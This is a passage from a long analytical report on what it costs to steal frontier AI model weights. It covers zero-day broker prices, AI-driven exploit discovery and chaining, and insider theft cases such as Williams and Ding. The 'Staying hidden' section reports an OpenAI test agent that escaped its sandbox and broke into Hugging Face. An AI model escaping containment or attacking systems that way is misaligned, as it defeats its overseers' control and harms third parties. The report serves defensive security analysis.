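A description of such a weakness might fit in a short document, so an attacker could steal it without moving terabytes past the developer's monitoring. No open-weight release is a substitute. The nearest alternative is to find the same weakness independently, and the companies argue that slowing their research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Stealing the unreleased models that helped find the weaknesses might make that search easier.

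The secret also keeps its value until the world stops using the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027, but many other organisations may take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, a state that has recorded old traffic could still read it after the change. A thief could also learn what the companies found without breaking into either one, because US government officials know about the weaknesses too.

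## What does a zero-day exploit cost?

An attacker who cannot find a zero-day can sometimes buy one, and some of the prices are public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled, lists about 150 of them. It reports a few of its sources incorrectly, but it is a convenient record of the prices brokers have advertised.

The best-known figures are offer prices, which brokers advertise for exploits. A broker can advertise $20 million and never buy anything. Paid prices, which come from leaked emails, court records or officials, are rarer and usually much lower. Buyers try to keep them secret. When news organisations sued for details of the FBI's purchase of a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, a US judge let the bureau withhold both the price and the seller's name, Digital Trends reported.

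### Sellers, brokers and buyers

Freelance researchers and small specialist companies sell zero-day exploits, either directly to buyers or through brokers. Brokers take a commission of about 15% to 17%, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026). The buyers are intelligence agencies, police forces, criminals, and companies that build exploits into spyware for governments. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that many states buy on the open market.

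States with strong hacking teams may buy very little. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied 207 exploits from a private research group that worked as a proxy for a state. The group had bought only 4% of the underlying flaws from outsiders and found the rest itself. Market prices are therefore a better guide to what exploits cost a weaker state or a company than to what they cost the NSA.

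Much of what outsiders know about the zero-day market comes from the leaked emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Hackers released the emails in 2015, and Tsyrklevich (*Hacking Team*, 2015) used them to reconstruct the company's dealings with exploit sellers. The emails show why two exploits for similar software can have very different prices.

One reason is how much the exploit achieves. Browsers run web content in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep malicious code from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs an exploit chain, a sequence in which one exploit gets into the browser and another gets out of the sandbox. In 2014 the broker Netragard listed a chain for Flash, a browser plug-in that played video and animation, at $215,000. It told customers that the sandbox escape alone had sold for $120,000.

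Exclusivity also raises the price. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, charged about three times as much for an exploit if he promised not to sell it to anyone else, which suggests he expected to sell each non-exclusive exploit several times. One broker offered a discount of only 20% on a Firefox exploit if the buyer was willing to share it, charging $84,000 instead of $105,000. A shared exploit is riskier because any of its users might expose the flaw.

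Buyers also pay for reliability. Hacking Team tested exploits before accepting them and paid in monthly instalments that stopped if the software's maker fixed the flaw. One of Toropov's exploits stopped working within a month, and he replaced it for free. When Hacking Team found that an exploit for Adobe Reader did not work on the newest version of Windows, the exploit's developer asked for another $30,000 to add support for it.

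Exploits also cost money to maintain. An update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw it uses, so someone has to check the exploit after every update and repair it if it broke. Ellis, drawing on talks by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, argues that on well-defended products this maintenance soon costs more than finding the flaw and writing the exploit. In Ellis's example, a $7 million exploit chain needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year.

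The same exploit can be worth very different amounts to different buyers. According to the compilation, the researcher Charlie Miller, who published an account of the sale in 2007, turned down $10,000 from one US agency for a Linux exploit. Another agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### What buyers have paid

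| Year | Buyer | Purchase | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hacking Team | Flash exploit, not exclusive | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Hacking Team | Flash exploit, not exclusive | $40,000 |
| 2014 | Hacking Team | Adobe Reader exploit | $80,500, after an asking price of $100,000 |
| 2015 | Hacking Team | Flash exploit, not exclusive | $39,000 |
| 2016 | FBI | Way into one locked iPhone | $900,000 |

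The compilation also lists a Windows exploit that Hacking Team negotiated down from $150,000 to $95,000. Tsyrklevich found signs that the company never bought it. The emails about it stopped before testing began, and the broker later listed it as still available.

Hacking Team's prices may not be typical, because many established sellers dealt only with governments and the company had to buy from smaller ones. It found that making an exploit could cost about as much as buying one. It paid a researcher in Singapore about $60,000 for a year's work, plus a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows exploit that could escape browser sandboxes.

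The $900,000 that the FBI paid to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone is public only because Senator Dianne Feinstein mentioned it at a hearing, as Tucker reported for the Associated Press. Azimuth Security, an Australian company, sold the FBI the tool, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Startup 'Azimuth Security' Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone*. The FBI found no new messages or contacts on the phone. Because the FBI already had the phone, the price is weak evidence of what it costs to hack a phone remotely.

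The largest sum is in the NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, a chapter of a secret budget request for 2013 that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency requested $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities". The compilation treats this as the NSA's whole annual budget for buying flaws, but the document lists it as an increase over the previous year, so the total must have been higher.

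The $25.1 million request was less than 4% of the $652 million that GENIE, the NSA's effort to break into foreign computers and networks, was to cost that year. The rest went largely on staff, contractors and equipment. Exploits' share would be higher if it included existing purchases and the pay of the NSA's own researchers. But even if bought exploits made up 10% of the programme's cost, doubling their price would have made the programme only 10% more expensive.

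### What brokers advertise

In 2015 Zerodium became the first broker to publish a price list. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, followed in 2018. The compilation gives these maximum offers, with a dash where it records none:

| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
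| Chrome browser | $80,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Microsoft Word or Excel | $100,000 | $300,000 | – |
| Microsoft Outlook | – | $400,000 | – |
| Apache or Microsoft web servers | – | $250,000 | – |

The highest offers are for zero-click attacks, which work without the victim opening or tapping anything. Crowdfense offered up to $9 million in 2024 for one that arrives by text message.

Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022), whom the compilation cites, estimated that brokers' published maximum prices rose about 44% a year, a rate at which an offer doubles in just under two years. The iPhone offers in the table rose more slowly, about twelvefold in nine years, or roughly 32% a year.

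There are two plausible explanations for the rise in prices. One is that Apple and Google have made their phones harder to break into, so a working exploit chain takes longer to find and sellers want more for it. This is the compilation's explanation for Android, whose offers overtook the iPhone's in 2019 after years of security improvements. But more governments may also be competing for the same few exploits, which would raise prices even if phones were no harder to hack. Both explanations fit the growing gap between phones and office software. Zerodium offered the same for Word and Android exploits in 2015, but eight times as much for Android by 2019.

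Costs are also hard to infer from offers. If researchers accept a broker's $2 million offer, somebody can produce the exploit for less than that. If nobody sells, the exploit may cost more, or the people who could write it may not want to deal with the broker. Brokers rarely announce which of these happened. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in 2019, enough for at most 18 chains that year at $2 million each if it bought nothing else.

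Advertised exploit prices can change a lot. In September 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian broker under US sanctions since February 2026, advertised up to $20 million for a chain that could take over an iPhone or an Android phone. By August 2025 its founder had reduced the offer to $2.5 million. The broker paid an insider at a US defence contractor $1.3 million for eight exploits, about $162,000 each. The compilation concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one, but this comparison is probably unfair because the eight exploits may not have included a full phone chain. Some buyers still advertise high prices. According to a TechCrunch headline from August 2025, a new startup was offering $20 million for tools to hack any smartphone.

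The compilation estimates that brokers pay researchers 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. But a researcher's fee can be much less than what the final customer pays. According to blkstone's (2017) reading notes, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, a vulnerability research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. For an exploit that Zerodium listed at $500,000, a researcher might get $150,000 to $350,000, while the firm would charge $1.5 million to $2.5 million. An AI developer estimating an attacker's costs therefore needs to know whether the attacker hires researchers or buys finished tools.

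### How long an exploit lasts

A $1 million exploit that works for five years costs much less per attack than one that works for a month. Ablon's 207 exploits, which date from 2002 to 2016, are still the best evidence of how long exploits last. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which medical studies use to account for patients who are still alive. They estimated that flaws became public an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

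The study also measured how often someone else found and disclosed the same flaw. This happened to 5.7% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and 40% with all 14 years taken together. At 5.7% a year, the owner of a $1 million exploit can expect to lose about $57,000 a year this way, even without using it. A chain is more fragile because it fails if any link does. A chain of three flaws, each with a 5.7% risk, has about a 16% chance of losing at least one within a year.

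The flaws behind these figures all came from one group, and Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. The study could also compare the group's flaws only with public knowledge, so it would not have counted cases where another state had secretly found the same flaw. Ellis thinks that software makers now find and fix flaws faster, helped by AI, and that the old figures almost certainly overstate how long exploits last in 2026.

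In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found much shorter lifespans than Ablon did for most software. They looked at 233 flaws that were already public, most of which attackers had used, and measured the time from the last major release before discovery to the release of a fix. For phones the average was 132 days. Much of the difference from Ablon's result comes from the choice of flaws, since a list of public flaws can't include those nobody has found yet. The lifespans of the exploits Hacking Team bought varied just as widely. Its first Flash exploit worked for about 17 months, the second went undiscovered until the company's emails leaked, and the third worked for less than a month.

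The same study estimated what it would cost the Marine Corps to keep at least five cyber weapons working for five years. Because fixes keep disabling weapons, the study's basic plan was to develop 100 tools, 20 a year. The estimates ranged from about $125 million to $375 million, and reached $625 million if every tool was complex and stopped working at the next minor software update. The prices in the model came from Zerodium's advertisements, so these totals may be as unreliable as the offers. But the study shows how quickly replacement costs grow when exploits don't last.

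How many zero-days attackers use is also uncertain. Google's threat analysts counted 97 in 2023, a figure that leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Why China's supply is cheaper

Chinese agencies can get many flaws without paying a market price, partly because of the 2021 rule Nevo described, which gives finders 48 hours to report a flaw to the government. Nevo says the flaws then reach China's hacking units, and some evidence from the country's national vulnerability database fits that account. Ellis cites research finding that this database publishes a flaw before its American counterpart 43% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Chinese state hackers are using the flaw. The researchers also found that the database had later changed 267 publication dates, which hid how long the Ministry of State Security had had to study each flaw.

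The rule supplies flaws, but someone still has to turn them into exploits. This takes skill but often little time. The group Ablon studied developed more than 70% of its exploits in a month or less.

Contests are another source of exploits. In 2018 China stopped its researchers from entering Pwn2Own, an international hacking competition whose organisers report the flaws to software makers. Chinese researchers entered the Tianfu Cup instead, where an iPhone exploit chain won $200,000 that year. Zerodium was then advertising $1.5 million for an iPhone chain. Chinese hackers later used the winning chain against Uyghurs. The prize was not the winner's only reward, and Zerodium might not have paid the full $1.5 million, but the state probably still got the exploit cheaply. The Tianfu Cup's total prizes peaked at $1.88 million in 2021 and were only about $140,000 in 2026, which suggests that the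 government now relies on other ways of getting exploits.

China also seems to get more use out of each exploit. According to *Crash, Exploit, and Burn*, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen's 2025 report for the Atlantic Council (summarised by Ellis), elite teams use a flaw first and then pass it to less skilled ones, often after a victim has detected it. In 2021 one Chinese group was using a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, two days before anyone reported it to Microsoft. Within 24 hours of the public fix, several other Chinese groups were exploiting it on a large scale.

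In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief's exploit is worthless once somebody discovers it. For a state that passes exploits down, a discovered exploit can still be used against everyone who has not installed the fix. An AI developer can shorten its exposure by installing fixes quickly, but in the Exchange case it would have had less than a day to do so.

Some Chinese contractors also sell access instead of exploits. According to a 2025 US indictment, i-Soon, which worked for Chinese security agencies, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A leak of its files showed a price of about $55,000 for access to Vietnam's economy ministry. These prices are a better guide than exploit prices to what a customer pays for a break-in, since the contractor could use a stolen password or an old flaw if that was cheaper than a zero-day. But a frontier developer should be a harder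 target than most government ministries, so i-Soon would presumably have charged more to break into one.

### What the prices mean for an AI developer

The best-known prices for zero-day exploits are mostly for phones, but model weights are on servers. Staff reach those servers from laptops, using browsers, office software, remote-access systems and machine-learning tools. In 2019 Zerodium offered between an eighth and a quarter as much for exploits of office, browser and server software as for an iPhone exploit. A developer that takes the iPhone price as its attacker's cost could overestimate that cost by a factor of eight.

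Exploits for equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, may be cheaper still. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compares Chinese, Western and Russian prices with prizes at Pwn2Own, which Trend Micro runs, and finds that exploits for these devices are underpriced for the access they give. Google Cloud reported that Chinese espionage groups used seven zero-days in 2022, more than any other state's groups, and focused particularly on network and security devices.

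Flaws in this equipment also seem to last longer. In the Marine Corps study, ten flaws in companies' network and email systems lasted 1,115 days on average, more than eight times as long as flaws in phones. With so few cases, a handful of very old flaws raised the average considerably, and the median was 510 days. Still, an attacker who has to replace an exploit every year or two spends much less than one who has to do so every few months.

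A gang could afford the asking prices for exploits on criminal forums. A 2024 listing offered an exploit for a remote-access product from Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, for about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive use. The security company Kaspersky looked at just over 20 listings and found that exploits giving attackers fuller control of a computer they had already entered cost about $60,000, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Buying the non-exclusive Fortinet exploit and one of these would cost about $90,000, less than a tenth of the $1 million budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. The attacker would still have to get from that first computer to the weights.

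Forum prices are even less reliable than brokers' offers, because a seller may be lying about what the exploit does or may have sold it to many other people. Exploits for known vulnerabilities are cheaper than zero-days. *Uncovering the market in vulnerability exploits* (BetaNews, 2023) reports forum prices of $8,000 to $25,000 for exploits of already patched vulnerabilities in Windows, a Barracuda email security product and Citrix's file-sharing software.

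The compilation records no offers for machine-learning software. Brokers may have few customers who want to attack it, or attackers may find its flaws so easily that they have no reason to buy them. RAND's experts gave even OC3 groups a good chance of planting code in the machine-learning software a developer uses, which suggests the second explanation. A developer could learn more by offering rewards, of the kind Schechter proposed, for flaws in the open-source tools it depends on. If people keep reporting flaws for $5,000 each, an attacker can probably find flaws in those tools for about the same price.

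## Is AI making zero-day exploits cheap?

AI has made it cheap to find flaws in a great deal of software, and often cheap to turn them into exploits. The evidence of lower costs is weaker for attacks on the best-defended products, and weakest for avoiding detection. An attacker has several separate tasks: finding a flaw, writing a reliable exploit, often combining several exploits into a chain, and using the chain undetected.

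### Finding a flaw

The most detailed cost figures come from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program's source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model to find a security flaw by reading the code and running experiments. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked their reports.

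A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, used a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is a better guide to the cost of finding it.

Even $20,000 may be too low for that flaw. If each run had one chance in a thousand of finding it, a thousand runs would miss it 37% of the time. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of finding it would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The flaw also only lets an attacker crash a machine, which doesn't help steal files.

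Searching for zero-days with AI has become cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests of seven publicly available models on one real zero-day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best model in the earliest test ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells tools that look for flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

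Finding a flaw no longer takes much skill either, at least in software that experts have neglected. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites.

### Writing exploits and chaining them

Until 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer on their own.

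The researchers also gave Mythos Preview 100 known vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Another, which needed two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both depend on a setting that most well-protected machines disable.

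OpenAI later did something similar on a much larger scale, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per working exploit, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Each exploit gives full control of a machine to someone who can already run programs on it, so an attacker would still need another way to get that initial access.

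Combining several flaws into one exploit has become easier too. Mythos Preview did this with two, three or four Linux flaws nearly a dozen times. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had built a chain of three Chrome flaws in six days, with help from a publicly available model. The chain let an attacker run code on the victim's Windows computer. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

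AI models still fail to exploit some targets. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It also failed to exploit a flaw in software that separates customers' machines in the cloud. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested a later OpenAI model on zero-day challenges in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite.

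### A simulated company network for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether advanced models can carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

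AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier networks had weak points planted for the models to find, but this one did not. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had taken it over in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

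The $168 would not buy the same result against a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the test shows that the models could find their own way through a network that follows many recommended practices, and that computing costs hardly limited how often they could try.

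### Staying hidden

These costs don't include the cost of avoiding detection. In AISI's simulations, an agent can try one thing after another without setting off an alarm, whereas a real defender might notice the first failure and cut off the agent's access.

The best evidence about noise comes from an accident in July 2026, which lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, reconstructs from the companies' reports. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its isolated environment and spent four and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. An attack like that leaves a lot of evidence. Hugging Face's security software connected the warning signs but rated them too low to wake the staff on call. The agent's many failures also made the successful steps harder to pick out afterwards.

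An agent that makes thousands of attempts is cheap to run but may not be hard to detect. A spy agency that wants to stay in a developer's network for months would have to limit the agent's attempts, which takes away some of the advantage of their being cheap.

### AI in real attacks

Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had used a zero-day exploit built with AI. *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (Bailey, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and used it to take over a university server. Amazon linked the agents' operator to China.

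Most AI-assisted attacks still use older weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, but the NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The models that reached real systems during companies' own tests that summer also mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. Attackers may have little need for a zero-day if they can get in with a password.

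### More exploits, but shorter lives

Cheaper searching lets more people find flaws, which adds to the supply of exploits. But other people's AI, including the software maker's, can find the same flaws, so an exploit kept in reserve is likely to stop working sooner, which reduces the supply.

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, calls such an exploit a half-day. It is technically still a zero-day, but it is in software that the best models examine so closely that its owner should expect to lose it soon. A half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day for a short time, which rewards attackers who can produce exploits quickly and use them at once. d'Antoine runs Margin Research, a company that does offensive security research. She also warns that an attacker who finds a flaw with somebody else's model may reveal it to the model's owner.

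Xint's V8 test illustrates the problem for anyone holding a stock of exploits, since a flaw that was out of reach early in the year cost about $4 to find by September. Even a rumour can be enough to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who found an unpublished one, before a public fix existed, by telling AI agents roughly what it was about. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws, and each repair may disable an exploit that somebody was keeping. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project alone repaired more than a thousand in one month.

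Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up the rediscovery of secret flaws. Ellis compares two studies from 2017, before AI had much effect. Ablon's found that 5.7% of secret flaws were rediscovered within a year. The other, of publicly disclosed flaws, found a rate of 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android. At 5.7% a year, a secret flaw has a 75% chance of going five years without being rediscovered. At 21.9% the chance is 29%, and if AI raised the rate to 50%, it would be 3%.

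Cheaper but shorter-lived exploits would help some attackers and hurt others. The yearly cost of keeping one exploit ready is roughly its price divided by its lifespan in years. At $1 million and Ablon's average of 6.9 years, that is about $145,000. If AI cut the price to $100,000 and the lifespan to six months, the yearly cost would rise to $200,000, so an agency that maintains a stockpile would be worse off. But a thief who needs an exploit for a single break-in would pay $100,000 instead of $1 million.

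### Have the top prices fallen?

Vlcek points out in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that brokers' highest offers for exploits have kept rising, even as automated tools for finding flaws improved. If exploits were becoming cheap everywhere, those offers should be falling. Vlcek argues that AI has removed the value of flaws that anyone can find by asking a public model and raised the value of flaws that only one party knows about. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI tools that search for such flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that public models are not enough.

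The prices are weak evidence for this. They are offers, and the highest match those Crowdfense advertised in 2024, two years before Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2026, lucavauda found the broker's maximums for iPhone and Chrome unchanged. Costs may not have changed, or the broker may just not have updated its list.

Ellis offers a better reason to expect high prices to last. Attackers needed about five separate components to take over an iPhone in 2015 and about ten by 2019, because Apple kept adding protections. AI can make each component cheaper while the whole chain stays expensive, particularly if one component still needs a rare expert. XBOW's six-day Chrome chain suggests that requiring a long chain is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for browsers.

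### Neglected software and a developer's own tools

AI may have a larger effect on software that attackers used to ignore. This was the argument of the 2025 paper by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, which lucavauda condenses into a simple formula:

**value of an exploit = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit**

Suppose a program has 50 users, and a criminal could make $1,000 from each. If the exploit costs $100,000, the attack loses $50,000, so having few users protects the program. If AI reduces the cost to $2,000, the same attack makes a $48,000 profit.

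AI developers use a lot of obscure software, including tools for labelling data (such as MONAI Label), scheduling training runs and storing results. The agent in the July accident escaped through a zero-day in an internal server that stored copies of software packages. Few people may ever have searched such programs for flaws, and breaking into one can get a thief much closer to the weights than hacking an employee's phone.

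A tool that an AI developer wrote for itself has only one user, but an attacker's profit from that one victim could be enormous. A state that wanted the model weights would probably have paid $100,000 for an exploit anyway, so the lower cost matters more for criminals. Mythos Preview can look for flaws in a commercial program without its source code, but it needs a copy of the program. If a tool runs only on the developer's servers, neither states nor criminals would have the source code or a copy unless they already had inside access. Open-source tools and products the developer buys don't have this protection.

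### Who benefits first?

Developers have the strongest models before anyone else and can use them on their own systems, with access to the source code. Attackers without access to these models can use open ones, and the NCSC has seen attackers buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

How far behind the open models are depends on the job. These results from July and August 2026, collected by lucavauda, compare them with the best closed models of the time:

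| Test | Open model | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding and confirming real flaws (score) | GLM-5.3: 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, developing exploits (score) | GLM-5.3: 54.4 | Mid-seventies |
| The most serious outcome in ExploitBench, running any code the attacker chooses | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17 | 28.5 |

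Open models had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated that they were about seven months behind on The Last Ones and much cheaper to run. A test that cost about $85 with Claude Opus cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. But AISI has warned that its earlier measurements of the lag may not apply to jumps as large as Mythos Preview's.

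A developer has to use these months to fix the flaws it finds, but much of the software belongs to others. When Anthropic published its results in April, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can fail thousands of times with little consequence, while a defender's agent that installs a bad update could shut down the whole company. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run, after a difficult transition.

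The value of the head start also depends on how often different searches find the same flaws. If they usually do, a developer that searches first can fix most of the flaws an attacker would find later. Vlcek says different tools searching the same code find sets of flaws that barely overlap. If that is right, a state with its own tools could still find flaws the developer missed, and its exploits would last longer than d'Antoine expects.

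### What this does to a defence based on exploit prices

The price of an exploit can now fall by 90% in a few months, which is a risk for developers whose security depends on exploits being expensive. The change is largest for weaker attackers. An attacker in RAND's OC2 class, a single professional with $10,000, could pay for 59 runs at Zero Energy's median cost. The attacker would need a model without safeguards, and real defenders would stop some of the runs, but budget would no longer be the main obstacle.

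States gain more from the time AI saves their experts than from cheaper exploits, since exploits were already a small part of what hacking costs them. Murphy and Stone cited an average of three weeks to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview did it in a day or less for some known flaws. If a team can attack both an AI developer and a foreign ministry in the same month, attacking the developer takes less time away from its other targets.

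Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can go through the tedious steps quickly. They expect defences to remain useful when they make a step impossible without another flaw. A developer's money is therefore better spent on removing access, for example by not connecting a tool to the weights, than on making the tool slower to break into.

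Developers can also measure the cost of breaking into their systems more directly than before. Schechter proposed paying outsiders for flaws. A developer can now instead run the strongest available model against its own tools, fix the flaws the model finds, and record how much it spends before another flaw turns up. If $1 million of searching finds nothing, that is some evidence that the tool would be expensive to break into, but the developer has to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

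## What does it cost to recruit an insider?

An attacker that cannot break into a developer's systems cheaply, or fears the attempt would be noticed, can try to recruit someone who already has access, and the theft may then need no exploit.

An outsider can bribe an employee, or force one to help by threatening to reveal a secret or hurt a relative. Some people help without pay because they believe in a cause or feel loyal to another country. A state can also send its own agent to apply for a job at the company. Other employees steal on their own initiative, then look for a buyer or use the files themselves. Intelligence officers often sum up these motives as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

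Bribery is the only way to recruit an insider that has a clear price. The bribe is just part of the attacker's cost, since somebody also has to find the employee, make the offer and risk being reported to the police.

### What known insiders received

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold eight of its tools to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that advertised $20 million for a phone exploit. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams approached the broker under a false name, and that prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the most. The contracts were worth more than $4 million, including $240,000 for the first tool and $2 million for the second. He received about $1.3 million before the FBI caught him.

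The tools were on a network with no internet connection. Williams could see all of its activity and logs, and he copied the code to a portable device. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company had Williams oversee its internal inquiry, which ended with the firing of one of his subordinates. He signed another contract while the FBI was investigating, and agents confronted him in August 2025.

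In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he admitted costing his employer $35 million, so the broker had paid him less than 4% of the loss. Zero Day later reported that the court had also ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution.

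Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files closer to an AI developer's own secrets, describing the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The Justice Department said he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, according to The Wire China, but he had a lot to gain from what he knew. A Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He later founded his own company and gave a 7% stake to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that normally pays $300,000 for a stake of that size.

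Google had software to detect such uploads, but Ding copied text into a notes program first, which removed the labels the software relied on. In December 2023 Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files, questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge in California to make it look as if he was at work. About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about a presentation he had given in Beijing. The FBI searched his house the day before he was due to fly back to China.

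A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but the judge threw out half of them in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the evidence supported the seven counts of trade-secret theft but not the seven counts of economic espionage, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

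A court sentenced Ding on September 1 to one year in prison less a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

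Sentences elsewhere in the chip industry can be even lighter. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*).

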